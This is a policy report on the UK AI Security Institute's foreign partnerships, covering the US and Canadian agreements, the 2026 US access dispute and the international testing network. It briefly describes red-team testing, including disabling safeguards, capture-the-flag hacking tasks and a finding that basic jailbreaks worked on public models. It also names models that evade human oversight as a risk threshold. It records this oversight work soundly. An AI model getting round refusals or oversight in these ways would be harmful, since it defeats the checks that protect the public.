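# The UK AI Security Institute's international partnerships: the US–UK agreement, Canada and the network of institutes

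## What the institute is and why it needs partners abroad

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government. Its staff test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to find out whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether people could lose control of them. The institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. American companies make most of the models it wants to test, and no British law requires them to hand one over. The institute has therefore put much of its effort into agreements with other governments, above all the United States.

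### From taskforce to institute

The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his Technology Secretary announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the taskforce, recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023.

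On 1 and 2 November 2023 Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China, signed a general declaration on AI risk. A smaller meeting on the second day, attended by ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies, did more to shape the institute. China was not part of it. The chair recorded in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) that those present agreed new models need rigorous assessment before and after release. The governments also planned to exchange staff, work towards shared test methods, and pass results to other countries where a model would be in use, if they could do so safely. Most of what the institute later signed with foreign governments covers the same points.

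Sunak launched the institute the same day, with the Taskforce's researchers as its core. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said it would not be a regulator or be responsible for decisions to release a model, and acknowledged that its research would depend on access to companies' systems. By 2026 the AI Security Institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, which is large for a government team of this kind.

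The institute's place in government is less clear than it was. It began as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its website still said it was part of that department in October 2026. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), oversees a department of the same name as the committee. A third department, the Cabinet Office, was the lead publisher of *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which the institute co-issued.

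Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary in the Labour government, announced the change of name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He wanted the name to reflect risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also added a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the new name better matched the priorities the team had always had.

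The renaming narrowed the institute's official remit, but its tests for dangerous capabilities, which are what foreign partners mostly care about, continued. Ministers had put biased outputs and discrimination among the institute's evaluation priorities in 2023, and the AI Safety Institute (2024) published an experiment on such bias. Its researchers asked a language model for career advice for a teenager who liked French and history. The model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time when they described the parents as affluent, and 13% when they described them as less affluent.

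### How a model gets tested

In pre-deployment testing, outsiders evaluate a model before its developer releases it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the institute published in October 2024, is its fullest public account of the procedure.

Before they receive a model, the testers write the tasks, decide how to score them, and draft the format of the final report, because the model may be released soon after it arrives. The developer then grants access, ideally to more than the version the public will use. The testers ask for a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and for permission to switch safeguards off and train the model further on chosen tasks. They want to know the most the model can do, since a determined criminal may find a way round the refusals. They also ask to talk to the engineers who know the model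 best.

Next come the tests themselves, in tiers:

- Light testing is automated. The model answers large sets of questions, and a second model grades the answers against experts' marking schemes. Running the tests takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- Standard testing adds people, who adjust prompts by hand, devise new attacks on the safeguards and read individual transcripts. It takes one to two weeks.
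- Elevated testing can take several weeks. Specialists probe the model at length, and the institute may run an "uplift" study, which compares how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as web search.

Surprising results at one tier trigger testing at the next. Staff described the tiers as a pilot and an ideal, so a given test may not have followed them exactly. Some tasks treat the model as an agent, meaning that it works over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. In a common format, the agent has to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text, called the "flag".

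The testers then report to the developer, early enough for its engineers to strengthen the safeguards before release. The developer still decides whether to release the model. The institute never declares a model safe, and it publishes only some of its results because others contain commercial secrets or material an attacker could use. Security officials and foreign counterparts also receive findings, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). This private channel may be more valuable to a partner abroad than anything on the institute's website.

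### Access by consent

The institute's testing depends on companies' consent. At Bletchley Park, companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and several have kept cooperating since, but the government cannot enforce that commitment. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) states that the institute has no legal power to compel companies to share models and that only legislation would change that. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the same gap in November 2026.

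The gap has had practical consequences. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, reported that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The report followed a White House request that American developers withhold new models from the British testers, which cut off access for 17 days. That is longer than a complete round of testing normally takes in the light or standard tiers above. An interruption of that length could cover the whole period between a model's completion and its release.

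In October 2026 the government sought a domestic remedy by tabling a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Even if Parliament passes it, the government would find the power hard to use against a company in California, and the American government might object.

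### What partners can supply

The institute wants three things from abroad: access to models, test methods whose results other governments accept, and people.

Access to frontier models depends mostly on American companies. Of the ten companies at the Bletchley testing session, only Mistral, which is French, was neither American nor American-owned (Google DeepMind is in London but belongs to Google). The institute gets models directly from the companies and does not strictly need a foreign government's help, but the US government can make cooperation easier or harder for them, and it has its own testers with whom the institute can share the work. A bilateral agreement with the United States is therefore the natural choice. The one the two governments signed in April 2024 covered shared access to models as well as joint tests. Agreements with countries that have few frontier developers can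 do little to improve access.

Developing shared testing methods requires a wider group of institutes. Small choices in how a test is run can change its results. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports a 2026 finding that agents solve harder tasks when testers raise the cap on the computing power they may use. Two competent institutes could easily test the same model with different caps and reach different conclusions about how dangerous it is. If a dozen governments each had their own set of tests, a developer would also have a fair excuse for refusing most of them. Hogarth argued in May 2024 that a network of institutes would spread the work and make it simpler for companies to deal with governments. The international network that followed in November 2024, and the joint exercises in which several institutes test the same models, best serve the aim of sharing methods.

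The institute also offers partners Inspect, its free software for writing and running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes, including the one in the United States, already use it. Sharing software lets one team rerun another's test without rebuilding it, though their results may still differ.

Staff are the scarcest of the three, because the institute recruits from the same small pool as the AI companies and pays less. Bilateral agreements help by allowing secondments, in which an employee of one institute works temporarily at the other. The institute also opened a San Francisco office, partly to recruit where the researchers live.

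The institute also helps its partners. In April 2026, after it had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She named France, Germany and Canada as partners. Britain has little power over the companies that build frontier models, but it has experienced testers whose help other governments want.

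### Memoranda and counterparts

Two governments usually set out what they intend to do together in a memorandum of understanding, which creates no legal duty. The wording tends to reflect this. For example, the Australian Government (2026) wrote in its outline of the memorandum with Britain that the two countries "aim to" share information, conduct joint research and support the international network.

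A memorandum gives officials authority to spend time on the work, names a contact on each side, and establishes in advance that staff may move or that findings may be shared across borders. Governments can agree one in months, while a treaty might take years. But neither side can go to court if the other loses interest, and a new administration can stop cooperating. A memorandum also doesn't bind AI companies, which are not parties to it. A joint ministerial statement, the form Britain used with Canada and Germany, is even looser.

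This report refers often to two counterpart bodies. The United States announced its AI Safety Institute during the week of the Bletchley summit and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Canada opened the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024. Both now use the initials CAISI. Below, CAISI refers only to the American body, and the Canadian institute's name is written out.

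The other bilateral links are lighter. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced a partnership with Singapore, through its Infocomm Media Development Authority, to build tools for evaluating frontier models. A partnership with France, through the national computing research institute Inria, followed in February 2024. Australia signed a memorandum in May 2026 that included staff exchanges (MLex, *UK, Australia announce AI security partnership*, 2026). It was still setting up its institute at the time. In June 2026 Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on research, testing and international standards, three weeks after the German government decided to found its own institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026). Britain was probably giving Australia and Germany more expertise than it received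 from them, for the time being.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 November 2023 | Britain launches AISI at Bletchley Park and announces partnerships with the United States and Singapore |
| 29 February 2024 | AISI and France's Inria announce their collaboration |
| April 2024 | Britain and the United States sign a memorandum of understanding |
| 20 May 2024 | Britain announces the San Francisco office and a partnership with Canada |
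| November 2024 | Canada opens its institute; the international network launches |
| 14 February 2025 | The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI |
| December 2025 | The network becomes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| 25 May 2026 | Britain and Australia publish their memorandum |
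| 30 June 2026 | Britain and Germany issue a joint statement |
| September–October 2026 | The White House asks developers to hold new models back from AISI; access returns after 17 days |
| 18 November 2026 | A Commons committee names the lack of legal power over model access as a gap |

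## The agreements with the United States and Canada, and the San Francisco office

### The memorandum of April 2024

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's Technology Secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, signed the memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. Donelan explained it to Parliament two weeks later in a statement, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024). She wanted the two institutes to have an "interoperable" programme of work, so that each could use the other's methods, and she told MPs that the institutes' staff were already building tests for models and agents together.

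The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a summary of the memorandum, lists five things the institutes intended to do. There is stronger evidence that they did some of these than others.

- Develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and procedures. This has happened at least in part, since the American institute uses Inspect, the British testing software.
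- Perform at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The institutes went further in late 2024, when they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together before release.
- Collaborate on technical research. The joint tests must have involved some. The summary names no projects, so there is little to check the rest against.
- Explore staff exchanges. "Explore" promises very little, and in September 2025 the two governments were again listing an exchange of talent among their intentions. Exchanges were probably not routine by then.
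- Share information across the whole of their work. Joint testing would be impossible without some sharing, but most of it would be private and outsiders can't tell how much there has been.

Under the last item, the institutes share only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". A developer that lends a model to one institute can limit by contract who sees the results, and a government can by law classify a finding or restrict the export of a technology. So the memorandum encouraged sharing but didn't allow the institutes to share anything they couldn't already.

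The summary also contains no promise that either institute would get models before release. The only test it specifies is of a publicly available model. The pre-release tests of Sonnet and o1 therefore depended on the two companies' consent, and the published terms did not oblige the US government to protect that arrangement later.

### The San Francisco office

Donelan announced on 20 May 2024, seven weeks after the signing, that the institute would open an office in San Francisco. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing our San Francisco office* says the purposes were to hire more top talent, collaborate closely with the American institute, and engage more with other AI researchers. Landi (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco office*, reported that the government expected to open it that summer and wanted to be near the large AI companies based there.

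The plan made sense for a small team. The AI Security Institute had just over 30 technical researchers that month, and they were several thousand miles from the companies whose engineers trained the models. A local office could recruit people who wouldn't move to London, and its staff could talk to those engineers in person. The expansion came while Britain was facing scrutiny over gaps in its regulation of AI, as NBC Boston's *Britain expands AI Safety Institute to San Francisco* noted, and the office would not close those gaps.

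The official record contains little about what happened next. The institute's announcement still describes the office as a plan and gives no opening date or staff numbers, so it doesn't establish that the office opened in the summer of 2024 or what its staff did in 2025 and 2026. Press accounts of the 2026 access dispute describe lobbying by a minister but no role for the office. This is unsurprising because the obstacle was the White House, and being close to the companies would not have removed it.

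### The partnership under a new administration

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, and in June his administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name four months earlier. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the two changes as part of the same shift, in which Britain gave up its commitment to AI safety to align with American priorities, leaving both institutes concerned only with security.

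The timing fits that reading, but "only" is too strong for the British side. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published RealityTest, which tests in five languages whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. That has some bearing on fraud, but it is not a narrow study of weapons or hacking. The new names may even have helped the partnership survive, because an administration that disliked the language of AI safety could keep working with a British body that had stopped using it.

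The two governments soon put the partnership into a new agreement, the Technology Prosperity Deal, which Trump and Prime Minister Keir Starmer signed at Chequers on 18 September 2025. Most of it concerns nuclear energy, quantum computing and AI for science, but one item names both institutes. Under the text of the deal, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, they are to pursue "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". The work includes best practice in measuring models and setting standards for them, a better understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and staff exchanges.

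According to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. "Refocuses" is better supported than "strengthens". The 2024 summary specified a joint test and wide sharing of information, but the 2025 item on the institutes includes neither. It gives more weight to measurement and standards, which help companies sell AI and help governments judge it.

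The deal is also easy to leave, because it commits no money and either government can end it by written notice. The notice takes effect after 180 days if the two can't agree on a date. The deal becomes operative "alongside substantive progress" on a separate US–UK trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal, so a dispute over tariffs could delay cooperation between the two countries' AI testers.

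It is unclear whether the deal is in operation in late 2026. It should not have ended the 2024 memorandum, because the newer text leaves existing agreements unaffected. On paper, then, the institutes had two statements of intent to cooperate when the White House intervened in 2026.

### The access dispute of 2026

The September request came after the US government had taken much tighter control of frontier models over the summer. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred non-US nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. Anthropic suspended both models for all users a day later. The department lifted the ban within three weeks (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use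 new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. In August it completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, which Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, linked to recent cases of AI agents breaking into companies' systems.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September, but gave access only to selected American organisations. AISI was not among the testers. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relayed the Financial Times' report of this on 9 September, along with fears that American developers were becoming protectionist. AISI had never before missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

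OpenAI behaved differently in the same week. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that AISI tested OpenAI's Astra model, which OpenAI itself rated as having a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. So the danger of a model's hacking skills can't by itself explain why AISI got to test Astra but not Mythos 5.1.

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to ensure American systems were secure before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason from the same official: "Because they're American companies".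 By this account, the United States already had the same policy for every new frontier model.

Britain responded mildly in public. After the Mythos 5.1 report, the Cabinet Office told reporters that AISI was still collaborating closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic". Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that AISI lacked access to the model. In private, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan lobbied Washington. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credited Narayan's efforts with restoring access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

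Much of this account comes from unnamed officials. Only a few facts have a named source. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was for American organisations only and that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access, and de Zoete acknowledged that AISI didn't have the model. The request is also fairly well supported, because Politico had two sources, one of them a senior American official, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. But the White House gave no public explanation. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, reports no immediate comment from the White House or either company.

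The evidence for the reversal is weaker. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), also from Reuters, attributes it to the Telegraph alone. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic again did not immediately comment. The article describes developers as free to give Britain early access, which would restore the voluntary arrangement.

It is unclear whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Butcher presents it that way, and Anthropic's reference to coordinating with the government is consistent with it, but the model came out more than three weeks before anyone reported the request, and the company hasn't publicly confirmed the link. It is also unclear how long the interruption lasted. The 17-day figure covers the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, but the White House must have made the request before 24 September.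 If the request did cause the Mythos 5.1 decision, AISI's access to Anthropic's newest models was disrupted for about 40 days.

It's also unclear how many models AISI missed. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly reported three days later that AISI would not get to test them, but neither company had confirmed this when he published. By then it was already too late to test them before release.

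### Should the Americans test first?

The American security argument has merit. A model that is very good at finding software flaws could find them in American power grids and government networks, so it is reasonable to find and repair those flaws before more people can use the model. Each additional group with access also increases the risk of a leak. The United States has its own testers at CAISI, which signed national security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) cites these agreements in its advice on which developers to review.

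This is a better reason for a head start than for excluding an ally until the American review is over. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that the AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, the main risk of theft is at the companies, and excluding the British testers does little to reduce it. The other American reason, that the developers are American, concerns who should control the technology and would apply equally to a harmless model.

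The main argument for giving Britain early access is that if AISI has to wait for another government to finish testing, British banks and hospitals may already be exposed to the model by the time AISI receives it. Narayan told Reuters that access gives Britain a window into frontier AI development, which would be of limited use if access came only after release. The United States also benefits from British testing, because a second team may catch what the first one missed and AISI shares its findings with allied governments.

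The British case is weaker for Mythos 5.1 than for most models because Anthropic never released that model to the public, so fewer people could have used it to attack British targets. The case is much stronger for a model on general sale, such as Opus 5.5.

The two governments could meet most of both needs by testing at the same time, perhaps after a fixed American head start of a few days. But Britain cannot hold Washington to such a schedule because the American rules are secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had not released the framework it completed in August, so outsiders don't know what time limit, if any, it sets for the American review.

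The dispute also exposed a gap in the partnership. Both US–UK agreements connect AISI with its American counterpart, now CAISI, but the request came from a White House office that neither agreement mentions. Good relations between the two teams of testers could not settle the matter, and a minister had to reopen access.

### The partnership with Canada

Canada was in the same position as Britain under the June export ban, and it has been a partner of the institute for almost as long as the United States has. Donelan and François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's science minister, agreed a partnership that Britain published on 20 May 2024, the day it announced the San Francisco office. Two years later, as finance minister, Champagne called the first Claude Mythos model "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers".

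The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) sets out a secondment scheme, shared priority access to Britain's new computing resource, and a joint research programme on "systemic AI safety". Systemic AI safety concerns harm from AI's effects on institutions, infrastructure and society, which testers can miss if they look at one model at a time. The computing offer was the most concrete of the three. Safety researchers often need many specialised chips for their experiments, which academic groups can rarely afford.

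Canada had no institute to send secondees from until the Canadian AI Safety Institute opened six months later. It's hard to tell how much joint work followed. The published outline doesn't give a budget for the research programme or the number of secondments. The two governments signed a broader Growth and Innovation partnership in 2025.

They renewed the AI agreement on 13 October 2026, two days after the Telegraph reported the American reversal. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits them to work in three areas:

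- On standards, they will develop security standards that each country can recognise, and choose priorities for international ones.
- On information, they will improve how they share it, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting where appropriate. Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They will also compare lessons on making their societies and economies more resilient.
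- On technical work, they will hold regular exchanges about frontier models, new risks and evaluation methods, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

Five Eyes channels are the most useful addition. A finding that a model can help attack a particular kind of network may be too sensitive to send between two research bodies, and intelligence agencies already have secure ways to share it. The wording on staff is less encouraging, because the governments announced a secondment scheme in 2024 but were "exploring" exchanges in 2026. This suggests that the original scheme stayed small or never started. The renewal doesn't mention priority access to computing or the systemic safety programme, though its work on resilience partly overlaps with them.

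| | United States, April 2024 | United States, September 2025 | Canada, May 2024 | Canada, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Shared approach and at least one joint test | Best practice in measurement | None listed | Regular exchanges on methods; coordinated tests to be explored |
| Staff | Exchanges to be explored | Exchange of talent | Secondments | Exchanges to be explored |
| Information | Across all activities, within law and contracts | None listed | None listed | Closer sharing, including through Five Eyes |
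| Computing for safety research | None listed | None listed | Shared priority access to the British resource | None listed |
| Standards | Joint work with other governments | Standards for AI models | None listed | Standards that both countries can recognise |

On paper, the Canadian renewal is now at least as ambitious as either American text, and it is probably safer from sudden reversal because the two governments want similar things. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, signed an international call for control of frontier models at the United Nations in September 2026. Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Starmer, promised at the same gathering to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Trump, by contrast, has argued that American developers should largely regulate themselves.

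But Canada can't give Britain the early access to models that it lacked that month, because the Canadian government has little say over when Anthropic or OpenAI shares a model. Canadian researchers can improve AISI's tests, and Canadian intelligence services can pass on warnings. If the White House had kept its request in place, Britain and Canada would have been coordinating evaluations of models already on sale.

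## The Seoul and Paris summits and the international network

### Seoul, May 2024

While signing agreements with individual governments, Britain also tried to bring the new institutes together in one group. It won backing for the idea at the AI Seoul Summit, which it co-hosted with South Korea on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after the Bletchley Park summit.

The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) records an agreement made in Seoul by Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. They wanted their testing methods to be compatible, and they listed steps that cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and writing evaluations together. The last paragraph makes a weak promise, a "shared ambition to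 develop an international network among key partners". *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the statement defined no specific goals or mechanisms.

AISI had announced a day earlier that it wanted to build such a network, but the Americans took the lead in creating it. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced during the summit that her department and its institute would help launch the network.

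Sixteen companies made their own promises on the opening day. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the main American developers along with Mistral, Samsung, Naver, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and one Chinese company, Zhipu.ai. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. The framework would define the level of risk the company considered intolerable and explain how the company would measure risk and keep its models below that level. The company would not develop or release a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below that level.

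These commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the international scientific report described below, welcomed them but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Compliance was partial. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared the twelve company policies it found in March 2025. One came from Nvidia, which was not among the original sixteen companies, so at least five of the sixteen were missing from the list a month after the deadline. xAI's policy was a draft.

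The text also gives foreign testers little support. A company assessing a model should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent evaluators, the government of the country where it has its headquarters, or other bodies that government approves. An American developer could comply while showing its models only to American officials, so the commitments would have been little help to AISI in the access dispute of 2026.

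AISI's main contribution to the commitments came six months later, in November 2024, when it led a conference in San Francisco with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, to help companies write their frameworks. The UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* lists planned workshops on setting thresholds, evaluations and how much to disclose.

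AISI had a more direct part in the scientific report. At Bletchley Park, governments had asked for a shared review of the evidence on advanced AI, loosely modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it, and AISI hosted the secretariat. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), also acknowledges comments from AISI. It appeared on 17 May 2024, in time for the summit, with advice from experts from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. According to the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, experts disagreed about what current models could do, how fast they would improve, and how likely extreme outcomes such as loss of control were.

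AISI published its first test results in the week of the summit. It reported that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's refusals, worked on the publicly available models it tested.

On the second day, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit. They singled out models that give meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons and models that can evade human oversight. China attended in person, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* doesn't list it among the signatories.

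### The founding meeting in San Francisco

The US Commerce and State departments hosted the Network's first meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US institute became the first chair.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations and sets out their aim of making the Network a forum for building a common understanding of AI's risks and how to reduce them. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, a fact sheet from the agency that houses the American institute, lists four areas of work: research, best practice in testing, common approaches to interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages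 of development. The meeting covered synthetic content (AI-generated text, images and audio), the testing of models, and risk assessment.

The fact sheet announced "more than $11 million" for research, nearly all of it on synthetic content.

| Funder | Pledge |
|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million for one year, for safe AI in partner countries, including work on synthetic content |
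| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Australia | about $1.4 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund, which developers and philanthropists finance | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

The total is right if it includes only one year of the Korean and Australian money. With all four Korean years, it is about $16.7 million. Britain isn't on the list, and none of the pledges was for testing models for dangerous capabilities, which is AISI's speciality.

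Synthetic content was a safe choice, though perhaps not the best one, because every government has to deal with fraud and child sexual abuse material. Before the meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) had advised members to choose urgent topics that suited the institutes' skills and on which they could do more together than separately. It particularly suggested agreeing on what company safety frameworks should contain. AISI took up that subject in the same city that week, but at its own conference, outside the Network's programme.

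Within the Network, AISI led the first joint testing exercise with the American and Singaporean institutes, and the members presented the findings at the meeting.

The members agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, "multistakeholder", iterative and reproducible. Almost anyone could accept that list, and it fell well short of the shared thresholds that governments had promised in Seoul to work on.

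### What the Network cannot do

The Network's members can agree on how to test a model, but neither governments nor companies have to follow their advice. One member, the European Union's AI Office, helps to write the codes of practice for frontier developers under the EU's AI Act, a legal power that the other nine members don't have.

Membership also does not give an institute a right to see anyone's models. The founding texts encourage sharing "as appropriate", and the companies are not parties to them. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to hold models back from AISI, although Britain was the Network's coordinator and the United States was a member.

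The most sensitive work also stayed national from the start. On the day of the San Francisco meeting, the American institute announced a taskforce with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other US bodies to test models for risks such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The taskforce had no foreign members, which is understandable because details of such tests can help an attacker. But this left the Network with the parts of testing that governments were comfortable discussing in a group of ten.

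### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the next summit, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025. AISI's largest contribution was the full version of Bengio's report, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), published twelve days earlier. About 100 experts worked on it. AISI again hosted the secretariat, which organised the review of drafts and gathered comments from companies and civil society groups. The writers decided what to do with the comments, and the British government said that neither governments nor industry had influenced the content.

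The report summarises evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how people can reduce them. It makes no policy recommendations, which probably helped to keep so many governments involved, since they could accept a summary of research without accepting regulation. Britain agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries found it a permanent home. The report has outlasted the summit it was written for, and it may be the most widely shared product of AISI's work abroad.

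The Australian government recorded that the Network held its second meeting in Paris. Members had also completed a second round of joint tests, and Singapore announced a joint testing report with Japan at the summit, according to MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025).

Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, noted that the Network's chairmanship was unsettled from the Paris summit until July 2025. It listed this alongside the change of administration in Washington and the UK institute's change of name. The American institute had been the chair, so the Network lacked clear direction while the new US government rethought that institute's purpose.

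The news from the Paris summit was mostly about its declaration, which pledged an open, inclusive and ethical approach to AI. About 60 governments, including China's, signed it, but Britain and the United States refused.

A British spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the declaration, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't do enough on "harder questions around national security". Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration* adds that Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. The United States gave no formal reason for refusing. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Vice President JD Vance had told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the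 administration also disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and diversity. The Law Gazette concluded that the two countries had refused "apparently for contrary reasons", since Britain wanted a firmer text and the United States a weaker one.

Britain's stated reason fits its policy at the time, though it was also convenient for a government that wanted good relations with Trump. Asked whether Britain was following the American lead, Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesperson said only that they were "not aware of the US reasons or position", which is hard to believe after Vance's speech. Silicon UK reported that an unnamed government source denied that Britain was trying to win favour with the United States. The declaration covered only civil uses of AI, as did the texts of the earlier summits, which Britain had signed. If "national security" meant military AI, Britain could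 have objected earlier. The reason makes more sense if the government meant criminals and hostile states misusing civilian models. AISI tests for that danger, and ministers renamed the institute three days later to emphasise it.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, criticised the refusal in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). Britain had started the series of summits but declined to endorse the declaration from this one. But the declaration was separate from the Network, and Britain and the United States both remained members.

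### A name without "safety"

In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. They confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety" from the name.

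The network's change of name can be read as a retreat from its original purpose. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names that year, and the network's work changed too. In San Francisco, the members had agreed on principles for assessing risk. But after San Diego, the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed as unresolved whether an evaluation should use a "risk model", meaning an account of how the thing being measured could lead to harm. Synthetic content, which had attracted the funding in 2024, is missing from the institute's accounts of the 2025 and 2026 meetings.

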